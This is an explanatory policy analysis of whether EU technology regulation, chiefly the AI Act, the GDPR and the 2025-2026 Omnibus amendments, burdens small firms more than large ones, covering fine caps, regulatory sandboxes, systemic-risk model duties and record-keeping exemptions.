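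The largest concession concerns fines. For most breaches of the Act, including failure to meet the duties for high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published in 2024, the higher of the two figures applies to ordinary companies and the lower to SMEs:

| Company | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
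|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 | 3% |
| Company just above the SME limits | €60 million | €1.8 million | €15 million | 25% |
| Very large company | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

Without the special rule, the SME in the first row could face a fine of €15 million, which is one and a half times its annual turnover. The GDPR has no such cap, so the same company could face a fine of up to €20 million under it. The EU had therefore accepted lighter penalties for firms below a set size, although the Commission had rejected lighter duties for such firms in 2020.

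Because of the cap, a company that outgrows the SME definition can see its maximum fine rise about tenfold. A well-funded start-up with only €200,000 in sales could be fined at most €6,000. If Voss's estimate is right, setting up a quality management system would cost the SME in the table more than the maximum fine for not having one. But the authorities can also order a company to take its system off the market, which is a stronger threat than a fine because it could put a start-up with a single product out of business.

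The cap on fines reduces the financial risk of mistakes for small firms, which should reassure their investors. But it does not lower the cost of compliance, which was what critics had complained about.

### A start-up in a regulatory sandbox

Tudorache recommended regulatory sandboxes in 2021 and said in 2024 that Parliament had "completely changed the philosophy" behind them. The original proposal treated a sandbox as an exceptional testing ground, but Parliament wanted a place where small companies could prepare for compliance, make mistakes and "say stupid things" to a regulator before entering the market. Every member state must set up a sandbox, alone or jointly with others.

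A start-up with twelve employees that has built software to rank job applicants, for example, will have to put it through a conformity assessment, because hiring is one of the high-risk uses. The founders can apply to the national authority for a place in its regulatory sandbox, perhaps together with an employer who wants to try the product. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires the authority to use transparent and fair selection criteria and to reply within three months. Entry is free for SMEs, though the authority may recover exceptional costs.

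The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan for developing and testing the software over a limited period. The authority explains what the Act requires and helps look for risks. It may find, for example, that the software gives lower scores to applicants who have taken parental leave. The start-up changes the model and tests it again, possibly with real applicants if the two sides have agreed on safeguards. Because the software uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. If a serious risk appears and nobody can find an effective remedy, the national authority can stop the tests.

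At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the start-up's activities and their results. The start-up can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, and the bodies that check its product must take them "positively into account" to speed up the process, within reason. But the report is not a certificate, and completing a sandbox does not give a company the presumption of conformity that it would get by following a harmonised standard.

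During the project, the authority cannot fine the start-up for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same protection applies to GDPR fines if the data protection authority was actively involved and gave guidance. But the start-up remains liable for any damage to others, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) points out. An applicant whom the software treated unlawfully during a test could still sue. The start-up must also meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before it sells the product.

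The sandbox could replace a good deal of paid legal advice for this company, and free, preferential access gives it an advantage over larger competitors. The Future of Life Institute cites results from a UK sandbox for financial technology, where companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment and authorisation was 40% faster on average. But the British regulator had chosen those companies, so they may have been better prospects to begin with.

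The limited number of places is a more basic problem. The Act requires that sandboxes "keep up with demand", but a regulator can give close attention to only so many projects at once. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), describes them as a way to examine "new and complex legal questions", which suggests that a small firm with an ordinary product may not be an ideal candidate. The original timetable also gave member states until August 2026 to open their sandboxes, the month most of the Act was due to apply, so a start-up might have had no chance to use one beforehand.

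### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models come closer to answering the charge that it entrenches large firms, because the heaviest duties fall mainly on large developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover these models, but Parliament was already planning rules for them when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act has what Breton called a "two-tier approach". The upper tier, for models that pose "systemic risk", adds duties such as safety testing and cybersecurity to the basic transparency rules.

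The main test for the upper tier is whether the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. Few companies can afford that much computing power. The Future of Life Institute reports that the research group Epoch had found only 15 such models worldwide by February 2025. OpenAI and Google therefore have to pay the upper tier's costs, but a small developer below the threshold does not.

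But the threshold is based on computing power, whatever the size of the company. One of the 15 was Mistral Large 2, whose developer, a French start-up founded in 2023, has to pay for the same kinds of tests as Google out of a much smaller revenue. A challenger therefore takes on the extra duties just as it begins to compete with the leaders. The cap on fines for SMEs does not help, because it does not cover fines for developers of general-purpose models, where the maximum is always the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover.

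Negotiators were concerned about small firms and open-source developers such as Mistral. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official whom Lin also published, recalls fears that too much regulation would put smaller companies at a disadvantage to larger ones. The Act exempts developers who publish their models under an open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model is in the upper tier. It also says that the targets in the codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, should reflect differences in developers' size.

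The rules may matter more to the many small firms that build products on other companies' models. According to Tudorache, some of the larger American companies argued that foundation models needed no regulation because they had no particular purpose, and that whoever turned them into applications should be responsible. That would have made start-ups responsible for models they had not trained and could not inspect.

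Parliament and the member states rejected the argument. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough information to understand what the models can do and meet their own duties under the Act. Open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from this requirement too. If the start-up with the hiring software uses a model from OpenAI, it can rely on OpenAI's documentation for part of its work. It still has to test how the finished product treats job applicants and pay for the conformity assessment.

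## 2024 to 2026: a second favourable report, then proposals to lighten the rules

### The GDPR report of July 2024

About two weeks after the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, the European Commission published its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The Commission repeated that the GDPR had created a level playing field and that many businesses saw privacy as a key factor in competition. It was more confident about costs than in 2020, writing that SMEs with low-risk processing "do not bear a substantial compliance burden".

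That is probably true of a bakery with a payroll and a customer list. But small firms that compete with Google, such as an advertising start-up or a new social network, tend to handle a lot of personal data, and much of what they do is not low-risk. The entrenchment charge is about these competitors, and the Commission's reassurance mostly does not cover them.

The Commission also recorded that SMEs in some member states found compliance complex and feared enforcement. It blamed uneven guidance from the national authorities and asked them to "allay any unfounded compliance concerns", which implies that the problem was partly one of perception. Its own findings suggest that there were practical obstacles too. A code of conduct lets an industry association work out how the GDPR applies to all its members, so that many small firms share a fixed cost. After six years, authorities had approved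 only two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. Businesses complained of slow approval and of having to set up an accredited monitoring body. The Commission's model contracts were more useful, and were used mainly by SMEs, since larger companies preferred their own clauses.

The argument that companies now had one set of rules had also weakened. Businesses named the authorities' differing interpretations as the main obstacle to applying the GDPR consistently. For example, the authorities in three member states each took a different view of the legal ground for using data in a clinical trial. The European Commission agreed that such differences raised costs, because a company might need different documents for different countries.

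### Whether the fines answer the charge

The European Commission's strongest evidence was on enforcement. Authorities had by then imposed more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland imposed €2.8 billion of this. Luxembourg imposed €746 million, nearly all of it in a single fine on Amazon. Together, the two countries, which host the European headquarters of many large technology companies, imposed about 84% of the total value. The Irish authority had also increased its staff by 79% since 2020.

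Germany and Spain imposed more than half of the fines by number (3,702), and few of the big platforms have their European base in either country. So most of the money came from a few very large fines on platforms, even though the majority of decisions concerned other organisations.

The large fines address one complaint from 2020, that the GDPR constrained the platforms in law but not in practice. If Meta has to pay for using data unlawfully, a competitor that obeys the law is at less of a disadvantage. But the fine does not reduce the competitor's own compliance costs, and it affects competition only if Meta changes its behaviour or the fine is large enough to hurt it financially. Google's parent company alone took in €4.2 billion in less than a week of 2023. The Commission wrote that fines had led companies to take data protection seriously, but its chapter on businesses, like the 2020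 one, contains no figures on market share.

### Draghi makes the charge himself

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had requested. Draghi made the entrenchment charge, arguing that EU technology rules were so burdensome that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, had the means to comply. He added that young companies might decide not to operate in the EU at all.

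The Commission at first kept its defence. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, took over digital policy in December 2024. The following month, in her answer to Parliament, *Parliamentary question E-002203/2024(ASW)* (2025), she wrote that the AI Act "limits administrative burden" because most AI systems fall outside its main duties and many developers of high-risk systems can assess their own products. For small firms with little legal expertise, she pointed to sandboxes, training and more than 150 EU-funded innovation hubs, which had delivered over 20,000 services to SMEs.

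The AI Act's narrow scope is a good reply to people who applied the 17% cost estimate to all of Europe's AI spending, but it does not help a start-up whose only product is high-risk. Self-assessment would save that start-up money, but mostly after technical standards for the assessment were available, and these were late. The 20,000 services amount to fewer than one for every thousand SMEs in the EU.

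In September 2025, at a Commission conference on the first anniversary of his report, Draghi said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European companies compared with American ones. He called for a radically simpler GDPR and for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. The 20% figure is close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, which is decent evidence that the law raises European firms' costs. But their data left out multinationals, so the estimate can't show that large foreign companies gained an advantage.

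### Record-keeping and company size

By then the Commission had already begun to amend the GDPR. On 21 May 2025 it proposed Omnibus IV, a package of changes to several laws that included the relief on record-keeping it had promised in 2020 to explore. Under the proposal, as summarised by the European Parliament, companies and organisations with fewer than 750 employees would have to keep records only of high-risk processing. Ten months before the proposal, the Commission had described these records as a useful way for SMEs to take stock of their data.

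In an explanation reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, the Commission said that companies face a "cliff-edge" when they pass 250 employees. They lose the benefits of being an SME and take on the same obligations as a multinational, which can discourage them from growing. The Commission estimated that nearly 38,000 small mid-caps would benefit.

Parliament and the member states widened the small mid-cap category. Under their deal of June 2026, reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026), a small mid-cap must employ fewer than 1,000 people and have either turnover of up to €200 million or assets of up to €172 million. The compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), extends the record-keeping exemption to all enterprises and organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees,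 other than public bodies. Turnover and assets do not count for this exemption, so a very profitable technology company with 900 employees could qualify.

The new exemption is also much easier to use than the old one, which a firm could lose just by running a monthly payroll. A firm below the limit will need records only of activities that are likely to create a high risk. It will also have to keep records if its core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data. A steel company with 900 employees could stop documenting its payroll, while a company with eight employees and a popular pregnancy-tracking app would still have to document what it does with users' health data.

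The new rule is a compromise between size and risk. In 2020 the Commission rejected exemptions based on size because a small company can do great harm. Under the new rule, a high risk still overrides the exemption for a company of any size. The exemption also reflects a point the Commission left out in 2020, that a company's size affects how easily it can cope with paperwork. The Council of the EU wrote that small mid-caps face administrative challenges similar to those of SMEs.

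The change may help firms with fewer than 250 employees more than the medium-sized companies that the 1,000-employee threshold seems to favour, because the smaller firms' existing exemption hardly ever applied. However, a firm still has to judge whether any of its processing is high-risk, and a small one may need a lawyer for that.

AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the package would cause a "massive erosion of data protection". That seems too strong for this amendment, which leaves people's rights and the other duties in place. A more modest worry, which the Commission itself used to raise, is that a company without records may not know what data it holds, which makes it harder to answer a customer's request or contain a leak.

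The savings are modest too. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), a Czech news report, gives the Commission's estimate as €380 million a year. Even if all of it went to the 38,000 companies in the original category, they would save an average of about €10,000 each. The package also covers batteries, industrial gases and stock market listings.

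Parliament approved the package in late November 2026, with between 572 and 627 votes in favour of each of its four laws. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported that the vote included the lighter register. The rules take effect only after the Council formally adopts them, and it had not yet done so on 27 November, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

### The amended AI Act

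The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It included one proposal to amend the AI Act and another on the GDPR, cookies and other data rules. The AI proposal was urgent because most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the Omnibus at €5 billion by 2029.

Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, start to apply.

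The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards and slow preparations in the member states had produced a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Eighteen months earlier, Virkkunen had presented the burden as limited. The standards had been Tudorache's main answer to the problem of legal costs. Associations of small firms had been asking for relief or delay because the standards and sandboxes were not ready.

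The delay applies to Google as well as to a start-up, so it does not by itself change their relative costs. It could still help the start-up more, since Google can manage without the standards. If the standards are late again, the start-up will have gained only time. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, thinks time is all anyone has gained. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

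Some of the other changes do depend on size. The regulation extends several of the Act's measures for SMEs to small mid-caps. In the Commission's proposal, these included the lower cap on fines, which would reduce the maximum for a company with €60 million in turnover from €15 million to €1.8 million. The maximum would still jump at the small mid-cap limit of €150 million in turnover, but it would roughly triple, from €4.5 million to €15 million, rather than rise tenfold as it does at the SME limit.

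The AI Act uses the Commission's original limits for small mid-caps, while Omnibus IV uses the higher ones. A growing company therefore has to check several definitions, which is an odd result for a simplification:

| Relief | Employees | Financial limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR record-keeping, current rule | Fewer than 250 | None | In force |
| GDPR record-keeping, new rule | Fewer than 1,000 | None | Council adoption outstanding on 27 November 2026 |
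| Small mid-caps under Omnibus IV | Fewer than 1,000 | €200 million turnover or €172 million assets | Council adoption outstanding on 27 November 2026 |
| Small mid-caps under the AI Act | Fewer than 750 | €150 million turnover or €129 million assets | In force since 27 July 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU also conceded that AI literacy duties created an extra burden "particularly for smaller enterprises". The 2024 Act required every company that develops or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff understood them well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This change may matter to more small firms than anything else in the regulation, since most of them use AI made by someone else.

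Supervision of large companies may become stricter. The AI Office will oversee AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model (for example, an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model), with exceptions in areas such as policing and finance, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office can now inspect premises and impose fines for breaches. In 2020 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for a central authority to deal with the big platforms under the GDPR. The EU has now created something similar for AI, though not for personal data.

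### Sandboxes in practice

Virkkunen and Tudorache had both relied heavily on regulatory sandboxes. The Commission published draft rules for running them only in December 2025, eight months before every member state was supposed to have one. The amended Act moves that deadline to 2 August 2027.

Spain went ahead with a trial sandbox, choosing twelve high-risk AI systems for it in April 2025. In December its AI supervisory agency published practical guides based on the work. Companies that did not take part can also use the guides, so these may help more small firms than the twelve places did. But the trial was designed to work out how to meet the Act's requirements, and did not test whether a sandbox helps start-ups reach the market sooner or raise money more easily, as the British results for financial technology had suggested.

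The new dates leave four months between the deadline for sandboxes and the start of the high-risk duties, whereas the old timetable left none. Four months is still tight, because an authority may take three months to answer an application. A start-up that applies on the day of the deadline could then have one month to agree on a plan, test its product and correct any faults before the duties apply.

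The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps. This could help companies in countries that are slow to open their own sandboxes. But a start-up with ten employees has the same priority as companies with up to 749, which are likely to be better at writing applications.

### Who gains from the GDPR proposals

The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus has moved more slowly. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as simplification. Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, so negotiations could not begin, and the changes were still a proposal in mid-November.

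Ministers say the reform will cut costs while keeping standards high. Teresa Ribera, who succeeded Vestager as competition commissioner, has warned against backtracking on digital rules. In July, Stan wrote in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) that industry thought the changes were too slow, while digital-rights groups thought they went too far. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argued when the proposal came out that it would mainly benefit big technology companies and do little for ordinary European ones.

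noyb's argument is strongest on AI training. The Commission wants to make it clearer that companies may use personal data to train AI without asking for consent, subject to safeguards. A start-up would benefit from knowing that its training data is lawful, and it cannot afford years of litigation to find out. But Meta and Google hold far more personal data than any start-up, so the same permission is worth more to them. The proposal makes no distinction by size here, although the Commission had just introduced one for record-keeping.

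The right to see one's own data raises a similar problem. Companies had told the Commission that people used access requests to gather evidence for lawsuits, and the proposal would make it easier to refuse requests that abuse the right. A single complicated request can take a small firm days of work, but Uber drivers have used the same right against a very large company. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers. Turki also notes that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment, which could have estimated how the gains would divide between large and small firms.

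The Commission's most disputed idea was a narrower definition of personal data, and it is harder to say who would have gained from it. Data would no longer have counted as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the people in it, even if another company could. A small advertising supplier that sees only code numbers might have escaped the GDPR, while a platform whose users log in under their own names would not have. In that case the change could have helped Google's smaller competitors while weakening privacy.

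White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition, and that the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the change. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's position a step in entirely the wrong direction.

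The Council also rejected a single EU portal for reporting security incidents, preferring one in each member state. A large company with offices across Europe can manage 27 national portals, but a single portal would have been a real saving for a small company that sells in several countries, without reducing anyone's privacy.
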